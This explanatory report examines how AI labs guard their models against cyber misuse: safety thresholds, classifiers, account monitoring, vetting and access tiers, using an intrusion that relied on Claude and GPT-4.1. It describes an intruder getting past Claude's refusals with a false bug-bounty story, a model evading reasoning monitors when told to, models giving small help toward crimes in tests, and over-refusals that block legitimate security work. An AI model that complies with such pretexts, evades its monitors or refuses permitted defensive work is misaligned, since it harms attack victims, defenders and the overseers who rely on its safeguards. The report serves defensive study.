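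The objection is therefore strongest when it is about unequal scrutiny. Under its framework, OpenAI has to report how a model could cause severe harm and how well each safeguard works only if the model reaches High. The framework also applies to new or substantially changed deployments, so an attack that uses an old model does not automatically lead to a new review. Requiring a review after any serious attack campaign would address much of the problem without changing the thresholds.

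### Who checks the lab's judgement?

OpenAI mostly oversees its own safety testing. It writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, even though stricter safeguards can delay its products. Its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommends removing that power and making the thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. The board's safety committee can supposedly halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

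The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

So far, OpenAI has leaned towards caution in its cyber designations, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and tightening its controls on Astra before it was sure about either. It may not always have a reason to understate a model's abilities, since security companies can also take a Critical rating as a sign that a product is powerful. Its judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate is more worrying. OpenAI released Astra two days after naming it Critical, and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to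 try.

Government institutes can provide a more independent check. AISI tests models from several labs on the same ranges, including the industrial one, Cooling Tower, so its results are more relevant to the risk at Monterrey than those from the tests OpenAI used for High. But OpenAI's framework does not tie any restriction to an AISI score. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release.

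In November, OpenAI signed agreements letting the outside auditors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study some of its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

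The four assessors will mostly examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. These questions matter after the Hugging Face incident, but they are separate from whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold and whether a stranger could misuse it. OpenAI could ask an outside body to assess both, since the framework already provides for independent tests of abilities and safeguards, though it lets OpenAI decide when a model needs them.

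On 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require every lab to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify who would enforce the limits. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity alone would be a poor guide to misuse risk, because it does not test how well a model works as an agent, which is what made Claude useful to the Monterrey intruder.

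## Can a lab tell an attacker from a defender?

A lab can only partly tell an attacker from a defender. It can often spot unusual use of an account over hundreds of requests, but it usually cannot tell whether the user has permission to break into the systems involved, because its software has no access to the agreement between a tester and a client. Labs therefore block some security work by default and relax the restrictions for some users after checking who they are.

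Labs protect their models in layers, each of which works from different information.

| Layer | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Nothing | Define what the other layers should stop, and give the lab grounds to close an account |
| Refusal training | The current conversation, including files and the results of commands | Make the model decline |
| Misuse classifiers | Requests and the model's replies | Block a reply, or pass the request to a less capable model |
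| Activation classifiers | Numerical activity inside the model as it writes | Pause a reply while another system checks it |
| Account monitoring | A user's activity across many conversations | Tighten the restrictions on an account, or suspend it |
| Human review | The record of a flagged account, and outside sources | Judge the whole pattern and make enquiries |

### How labs sort cyber requests

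An intruder will ignore the usage rules, but the other safeguards depend on them. Anthropic has published a detailed scheme for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in 2026. The scheme's classifiers sort cyber requests into four classes.

| Class | What the classifiers should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block everything | Sabotage of water, power or other physical processes; malware; command and control; theft of data |
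| High-risk dual use | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known users | Penetration testing; password attacks; lateral movement; security assessments of SCADA systems and PLCs |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find |
| Benign | Allow | Patching; log analysis; incident response; network administration |

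Industrial systems appear in the top two of Anthropic's classes. Anthropic prohibits any attempt to manipulate a physical process by digital means, but treats security assessments of industrial systems as high-risk dual use. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* for vetted professionals, only organisations with the highest level of access may test critical infrastructure, and nobody may cause physical damage.

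Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk class differ in who is doing it and under what authority. A classifier cannot determine either, so Fable 5 should refuse such requests from attackers and defenders alike.

The Monterrey intrusion shows that one operation can span several of these classes. Claude's command-and-control program would be prohibited, and its password guesses would be high-risk. Its survey of the office network might have passed for network administration. GPT-4.1's analysis of server data looks much like the log analysis that Anthropic classes as benign.

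For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of chained exploits unless the user has vetted access. It also planned Astra's safeguards around three catastrophic scenarios, one of which is the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure. Google's much shorter December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars help with malware and with disrupting infrastructure, but allows exceptions for purposes such as education and science.

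### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests and help with legitimate ones. The model has to judge each request from the conversation, and a user can lie.

According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, the intruder told Claude that they were pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to outsiders who report security flaws, and eventually overcame its objections. The claim was false but plausible, because bug bounty hunters do attack other people's systems with the owners' permission.

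Refusal training can also work less well when a model takes actions than when it answers in conversation. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and that in a few cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards serious crimes. This matters for intrusions because they mostly involve running commands, and a model may run a command without writing anything that looks like harmful advice.

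OpenAI has tried to fix this by training its models in simulated tasks based on real cyber-related use, so that they learn to act safely as well as answer safely. It also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary, under which it refuses most dual-use work on higher-risk accounts. This is a sensible use of refusal training, but it depends on another layer to identify those accounts correctly.

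### Classifiers and the problem of rare attackers

A misuse classifier is separate from the model it monitors, so a prompt that gets the model to comply may not get past the classifier. OpenAI's system for Astra has two stages. Fast classifiers scan every conversation for material related to cyber or biological risks and pass anything they find to a slower model that reasons about safety policy. The slower model identifies what kind of threat a reply presents, if any, and blocks the most dangerous replies.

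When Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 detect a risky cyber request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also blocks prohibited and high-risk requests on its Opus and Sonnet models, so the switch does not let the user escape the restrictions.

Classifiers need to read replies as well as requests. The Monterrey intruder never asked about industrial systems, so a classifier that read only the prompts would have found nothing industrial to flag. The warning sign was in the reply, where Claude named the gateway as a high-value target.

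Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a lab receives a million cyber requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate ones. It therefore raises 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 9% of its alerts are correct.

These figures are invented, and so are the variations below.

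| Design | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| More sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| First design plus a second check with the same error rates, making unrelated mistakes | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| First design plus a second check that repeats one in five of the false alarms | 903 | 1,998 | 31% |

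The more sensitive classifier blocks 40 more malicious requests and 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 999 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. Anthropic deliberately accepts this kind of trade-off. It calls the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. It kept a wide margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, but now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

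A second classifier helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. But a request that confuses one will often confuse the other, because an authorised attack looks like an unauthorised one. The last row of the table is therefore probably more realistic than the row above it.

False alarms also disrupt agents more than chatbots, because an agent may send hundreds of requests in one job. At a false alarm rate of 1% per request, a legitimate job with 200 requests has an 87% chance of triggering at least one alert, if the errors are independent. If a lab stopped the whole job at the first alert, its agent would be almost useless for security work.

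### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

As a model produces each word, it computes many numbers, called activations. An activation classifier looks for patterns in them that tend to come before harmful content. In OpenAI's public version of Astra, the reply pauses when the classifier finds such a pattern, and a separate check examines the text. OpenAI then blocks the reply or lets it continue. OpenAI uses these classifiers for higher-risk cases and has to train a new set for each model because the patterns differ.

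Activation classifiers can catch a harmful reply before the user has read it. They may also be harder to evade with unusual wording, since they respond more to what the model is working on than to how the user asked. But they cannot determine whether the user has permission, because activations can show that the model is writing a network scan, and perhaps that it is treating the user as suspicious, but not who owns the network.

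Examining a case more closely also takes time. OpenAI also monitors models inside the company with activation classifiers, which pass concerns to slower and more expensive automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That would be useful in a campaign that lasts weeks, but too late to prevent an attack as fast as the 16-minute one in Booz Allen's mock factory. For fast attacks, the lab needs a check that can stop the model immediately, even though quick checks make more mistakes.

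### Why single requests mislead

In May 2026, OpenAI gave its clearest account of what its models had done in Mexico. It told Infosecurity Magazine that someone had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). It called such large-scale data analysis "inherently dual use" and said it could support legitimate security work and incident response. OpenAI had banned the accounts involved. This was more candid than its February statement that its tools had refused to comply.

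OpenAI is right about the individual requests. After a break-in, a company needs to know what each of its servers does, which accounts can reach it and what an attacker might do next. An investigator could send GPT-4.1 the same configuration files the intruder sent, and should get an answer.

The statement is less convincing as an explanation for the whole series. According to Gambit, GPT-4.1's thousands of reports on the tax authority's servers listed the next targets and the credentials to use. Incident responders also study the routes an attacker might take, but normally to close them. Repeatedly picking a next target looks more like the work of an intruder or a hired tester. A lab could have narrowed the possibilities further by asking whether the account had any connection with the tax authority.

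The general problem, as OpenAI describes it in its system card for Astra, is that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools into a harmful workflow". Judging each step more strictly would not solve this, because some of the steps are harmless by any reasonable standard, so the lab has to look at the steps together.

### Judging the whole account

Account monitoring makes weak evidence much more useful. The Mexican campaign involved 1,088 prompts to Claude Code. Suppose they all came from one account and a classifier flagged only 30% of them. The attacker would still trigger about 326 alerts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a legitimate user who sent the same number of prompts would trigger about 11.

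A lab could easily separate those two accounts by reviewing any account that reaches 25 alerts. The legitimate user would almost never reach that number, while the attacker would reach it after about 83 requests on average. The campaign averaged 32 prompts per session, so the attacker would reach 25 alerts during the third of its 34 sessions. A classifier could therefore expose an attacker early even if it missed most of the attacker's requests.

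The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the attacker uses a single account, and either assumption could be wrong. An attacker who spread the work evenly over 20 accounts would trigger about 16 alerts on each, below the limit of 25. The lab could respond by measuring the share of requests that trigger alerts, which would still be 30%. But if the attacker used hundreds of accounts with two or three requests each, the lab would have to work out that the accounts were linked.

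A bigger problem is that one user's false alarms are not independent of each other. The 1% false alarm rate is an average across everyone who asks about security, including students and administrators. A penetration tester who spends all day breaking into clients' networks might set off the classifier with 25% of their requests, because the work so closely resembles an attack. That tester would trigger 272 alerts, compared with the intruder's 326. Account monitoring is good at finding people who do offensive security work, but much worse at identifying which of them have permission.

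Human reviewers then have to tell attackers from defenders. Suppose that 100,000 accounts do security-related work, including 500 professional testers and 20 intruders, and that exactly these 520 exceed the limit. Only one flagged account in 26 would belong to an intruder, but reviewers could read through 520 accounts, whereas they could not read a million separate requests.

A reviewer can look up a company, notice that the data comes from several unrelated victims, or ask the user for an explanation. The Mexican case would probably have looked suspicious quite quickly, because one user had access to the internal systems of a tax authority, an electoral institute and a water utility, and few consultants have such a range of clients.

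OpenAI escalates some accounts from automated to manual review. Depending on the case, it may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, restrict the account's access to advanced abilities, or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because it can also catch valuable defensive work. Many of OpenAI's business customers build products for their own users. Unless the business labels each user's traffic, OpenAI cannot easily act against one user without affecting the rest.

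Reviewers also need records. Anthropic normally keeps data from vetted security users so that it can look for misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated safety flags. It restricts the scheme on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support that review. However, some organisations taking part are exempt from having their data kept. They may have good reasons, since a record of a company's unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, but Anthropic will find it harder to spot an attack carried out slowly through those accounts.

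### What proof of permission could a model ask for?

The simplest thing to ask a user for is a document, such as a contract that lists the systems and dates of a test. A model can compare the document with what the user is doing but cannot confirm that it is genuine, and anyone can use a model to write a convincing contract. Asking still has some value, because a casual attacker has to lie in detail and a reviewer has something to check later.

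A bug bounty claim is easier to test. Many organisations publish their programme rules, so a model with web access could check whether a programme exists and covers the system in question. Such rules are very unlikely to allow a participant to take millions of taxpayers' records. A model could therefore have challenged the Mexican intruder's story without knowing who the intruder was, although private programmes would still be hard to check.

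The user could also prove control of a system by making a change that only an administrator can make. Anthropic already does this when customers link a cloud account to its vetting scheme, by having them run a command in the account. The method works well for a developer who wants to test their own website from outside.

A test of whether the user controls a computer works badly after a break-in, because the intruder may control it too. In Mexico, the intruder could already run commands on the victims' machines and so might have passed. The test also doesn't cover an industrial controller behind the computer, which may belong to a different department or company.

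The best evidence that a test is authorised is confirmation from the system's owner through a separate channel, such as a telephone number that the lab finds itself, since one supplied by the user can't be trusted. Labs could also build a service in which owners register authorised tests and the model checks each target address against the register. This would work quite well for planned tests of known systems, but it would be awkward in an emergency, when a utility needs help in the middle of the night and nobody has registered the work.

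Anthropic currently mostly checks the organisation in advance and leaves the approval of individual tests to its customers. Companies and governments that want access for their own attack teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Small testing firms without a recognised accreditation must provide evidence such as a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

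Identity checks can establish that a firm does penetration testing, but not that a particular target has hired it, and they would not help if an intruder took over one of the firm's accounts. OpenAI's list of threats includes compromised trusted users and work outside an approved scope. The checks reduce uncertainty about a user, but the lab still needs to monitor what the user does.

### How labs test their safeguards

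Labs test whether people can get past their safeguards, and measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic uses models to grade many of Claude's answers, and people check the grades. It also works with governments and companies on cyber risks.

Four private organisations acted as red teams, or outside testers, and looked for jailbreaks in Astra, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. OpenAI told them which part of its defences had blocked an attempt, so they had more help than an ordinary attacker. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. To meet them, a jailbreak had to unlock prohibited help while leaving the model's abilities largely intact.

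OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company then added protections against them. The search had access to Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, which outsiders do not. One part used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The outside testers' result is encouraging, but it does not mean that there were no jailbreaks to find. Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which seems about right for both companies.

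*Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 96.72% of malicious requests to Claude Code, compared with 83.31% for Opus 4.6 and 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6. The share of requests not refused fell from about one in six with Opus 4.6 to about one in thirty with Mythos Preview. When the Mexican breaches became public, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 had better tools for disrupting this kind of activity.

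A small failure rate can still matter when an attacker is persistent. Without the surrounding classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's adversarial cyber prompts, so 8.5% got through. An attacker with that chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI also runs a harder test, in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

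A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model, refused 87.5% of the same adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high safety scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

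Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with five levels from informational to critical. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets the lowest rating whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

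That is a fair way to treat one well-known flaw, but it could understate the risk in a case like Monterrey. Claude's framework used only public techniques, so a jailbreak that got Claude to write it might score low for capability, even though the framework saved the intruder time. Anthropic can raise a rating when the formula seems to understate the risk, and it may need to do so for jailbreaks that mainly help people use existing techniques faster.

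Most of these measurements concern single prompts or conversations, so they give little indication of how soon a lab would notice a long campaign. A lab could test this better by replaying the recovered Mexican sessions through its current safeguards, alongside records of authorised penetration tests, and counting how many requests pass before it flags each account and how many authorised testers it flags by mistake. OpenAI did part of this after the Hugging Face incident, when it tested its existing production safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

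### What wrongful refusals cost defenders

Blocking a legitimate request can leave a real weakness in place. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic says users do not need special access to patch known issues, so the block was probably a mistake even by Anthropic's own rules. This is a single angry anecdote, but given the false alarm arithmetic, there will probably be many more like it.

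Professional researchers have the same complaint. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that commercial models may refuse to analyse how someone could exploit a flaw even when the product's owner has given permission. A month later, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) described Claude refusing to read another AI agent's code during an investigation. Such a delay does more harm during an attack than during routine work, because the intruder may still be inside the network.

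*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hackers put a fake request about nuclear weapons into a malicious script, apparently hoping that a defender's AI tool would refuse to examine it. A safeguard that treats all alarming text as the user's own request can therefore protect malware from analysis.

OpenAI's tests give the best measure of what defenders lose to safeguards. The public version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attacker could exploit a flaw. With vetted access, Astra completed 92%, so safeguards rather than a lack of ability account for most of the difference. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

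Attackers can do harm with proofs of concept, so OpenAI has good reason to restrict them. But they also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. That decision is especially important in a plant, where engineers may have to wait weeks for an outage before they can install a patch. Without a proof of concept, they may spend the outage patching a flaw that nobody could have exploited.

The restrictions are easier to justify where defenders can get the same protection in a safer way. A small water utility that cannot use Fable 5 to attack a copy of its own gateway can still ask for help with firewall settings, patches and suspicious log entries, all of which Anthropic intends to allow.

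## Who should get models with fewer cyber restrictions?

Once labs have confirmed who is asking, they should give most defenders a model that will investigate attacks and check software for flaws. They should give far fewer people a model that will carry out attacks, and only for use on systems those people have permission to test. OpenAI and Anthropic now divide access roughly along these lines. A small water utility gains little from either kind of access unless someone can act on the results, so it may benefit more from a security firm that runs the model on its behalf.

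### From application to withdrawal

An administrator can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program once for a whole organisation, or a researcher can apply alone. Applicants show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

Anthropic then asks for stricter security precautions at each higher level of access. Every organisation needs multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It must also replace its API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Teams that want to run attacks must add background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys, but the company relies largely on the applicant's word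 for background checks.

Once a large company is approved, an administrator assigns access to particular roles or workspaces, with at most 75 people in the middle tier and 25 in the highest. Some activities remain off limits to all of them, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

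OpenAI's process is similar, but its contract puts more of the risk on the customer. Under its terms for business applicants, giving false information is a breach of contract, and customers must immediately report any suspected misuse of their accounts. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. If a third party brings a claim over misuse of an account, most customers must cover OpenAI's costs, which gives them a financial reason to watch their own staff.

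Anthropic has measured what each tier changes. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked, out of 50 | Attempts that succeeded, out of 50 |
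|---|---|---|
| Public version | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), which is practically the same as the Red Team rate of 68%. On this benchmark, a Red Team user gets nearly the unrestricted model, so Anthropic has to rely mainly on its checks before approval and its monitoring afterwards. The Defense Access result is more reassuring, because someone who stole a Defense Access account and tried to run a whole attack would usually set off a block.

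### How the two labs' programmes compare

OpenAI first gave access to people who passed identity checks, while Anthropic started with a list of chosen organisations. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated verification and later added tiers for people who proved more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In May it announced a limited preview of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The preview version differed from GPT-5.5 only in being more permissive. The full version was also slightly more capable, and OpenAI reported that it scored 85.6% on the security benchmark CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

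Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defenders, now uses the Trusted Access rules. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* help page recommends GPT-5.5 with adjusted safeguards for most defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attack work. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that OpenAI has since added newer models under the names Blue and Red. Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for security work, and Red offers specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November, OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber available to a small group of customers.

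Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, giving Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It added about 150 more organisations in June. A separate scheme gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic combined the two schemes and announced the new version in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

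| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals; decisions in about two days |
| Authorised attacks | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access, for organisations only; about two weeks, currently longer |
| Highest-risk testing | GPT-6 Cyber, for a small group | Specialized Access, for organisations that test systems such as power grids; no set time |
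| Members | No total on the Daybreak page | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June, now moving to Specialized Access; no total for the new programme |
| Help with costs | $1 billion in subsidised access over six months | Up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing |

Two hundred is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic estimated would probably need the most advanced cyber tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

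### The argument for a head start

Anthropic justifies Glasswing by arguing that powerful models will help anyone who uses them find hidden flaws in software, so the software's maintainers should look for those flaws first. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers patched it. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

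The argument works if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found and install the fixes before attackers catch up. Defenders have found many flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data.

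Repairs have come much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about 7% of the flaws. The data came from 33 organisations, some of which may have reported flaws but not fixes, so the real share could be higher. The share is higher for OpenAI's open-source project, at about 24%. The *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects, and maintainers have accepted 458 patches. But that project is much smaller, and experts check the findings and help to develop the patches.

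A patch protects only the customers who install it. It can put the others at greater risk for a while, because attackers can study what the patch changed. Hitachi, the Japanese industrial company, says AI is significantly shortening the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. Industrial plants are usually slow to install patches, so a programme that speeds up repairs helps them much less than it helps customers who patch quickly.

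### Stolen accounts, insiders and gatekeepers

On 21 April, two weeks after Glasswing began, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a third-party supplier's systems. OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous*, which relays that report, describes them as members of a Discord community who were curious about unreleased models and not malicious. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Vetting Glasswing's members does not prevent outsiders from gaining access through a supplier.

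Some members could also misuse their own access. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places in the Specialized tier, 5,000 people would have the fewest restrictions. If one in a thousand misused their account or lost control of it, five accounts could be used for attacks with a very capable tool. The rate is invented, but at any plausible rate, giving more people access would lead to more misused or lost accounts, so the seat limits are worth the inconvenience they cause.

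Another objection is that labs now have considerable power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access may determine whether a security company's products can keep up with a competitor's.

Governments have some of this power too. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Its October guidance says it also considers the laws an applicant operates under, whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria are sensible, but the joint review means that an electricity company outside the US depends partly on the US government for access to the strongest tools. The US government has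 also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic now offers newer versions of both.

The Monterrey utility might have had difficulty getting into Project Glasswing. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing press reports, lists 14 countries in the June expansion, and Mexico is not among them. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic said there were more than 15. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new members or their countries.

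Mistakes in vetting are also hard to correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher says that Anthropic accepted him at once, while OpenAI's system rejected him even though he had passed its identity check. Support staff told him they could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, and he suspects a software bug. Still, a lab that decides who may use defensive tools should give rejected applicants a reason and let a second person review the decision.

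All this is a better argument for making the defensive tier easy to join and keeping the offensive tiers small than for abandoning vetting. Without vetting, developers would have to give the unrestricted model to everyone, including people like the Monterrey intruder, or to nobody.

### Have industrial operators benefited?

Glasswing's launch partners mostly made operating systems, browsers, cloud services and security software. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that industrial suppliers were annoyed at being left out.

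Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, argued in *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* that finding flaws in a PLC may require the physical device, knowledge of unusual protocols and an understanding of the machinery it controls. A crash that would only force an office computer to reboot could send a turbine out of control. Nozomi said specialists with this knowledge appeared to be missing from Glasswing, and offered itself as one.

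Nozomi plainly wanted an invitation, but it was right about the launch list. Its argument about the June expansion was weaker. Anthropic said the expansion included power and water organisations but had not named them, so Nozomi could not have known how many were industrial specialists.

Several have joined since, including Hitachi in June and Nozomi by 19 July, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security*. Dragos has also joined and will use the model to look for flaws in its own platform, which runs inside power grids and water systems. This is useful because a flaw in a monitoring product could expose every plant that uses it.

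On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program specifically for OT. It offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect these systems. It has 11 partners, according to Constantin (2026). Most of the help will reach plants indirectly. Hitachi (2026) describes the programme as a way to build Claude into the products of companies that already serve infrastructure operators.

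The complaint about the partner list is therefore largely out of date, but the complaint about patching still applies. Suppose attackers get an equally good model nine months after defenders do, and finding and repairing a flaw takes the first four months. An office can install the patch the following week. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year, at a time unrelated to the patch, has only a 42% chance of stopping in the five months left before attackers get the model.

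Knowing about the flaw still helps, because engineers can block the connection an attacker would need or move the device behind another firewall, though they need to understand the process to do this safely. When Anthropic announced the October programme, it admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Constantin quotes a description of this infrastructure as "Hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

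Finding unknown flaws would also have done little to protect the gateway in Monterrey, where the intruder was guessing passwords.

### What a small utility could use

Anthropic says most infrastructure operators that want direct access should apply for Defense Access. The program covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. But a utility with no security staff has nobody who can ask a model for this help or judge its answers.

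A managed service is a better fit. A security firm's staff run the model on the utility's systems, and the utility receives a finished report or a corrected configuration. Anthropic approves each service separately, in about a week. OpenAI normally bars Trusted Access members from using their access for customers, but it lets approved partners offer services in which, by OpenAI's description, trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results.

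Some products run the model in the background. A utility's existing security software might use it to produce a list of patches, without letting the customer ask for an attack. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest kind and that this arrangement is much safer. It also avoids most vetting problems, because the lab has to check a few suppliers instead of thousands of utilities. But those suppliers become more attractive targets for thieves.

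Funding is also available, at least in the United States. Anthropic offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments $15 million in credits, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. Smaller bodies can apply for up to $100,000, and those that oversee water or power may get more. At $100,000 each, the fund would cover 150 governments. OpenAI's $1 billion is also open to infrastructure operators and local governments, which can register their interest. Credits pay for computing, but a small utility is more likely to lack engineers' time than computing. The weekly training and hands-on support in Anthropic's scheme may help more than the credits.

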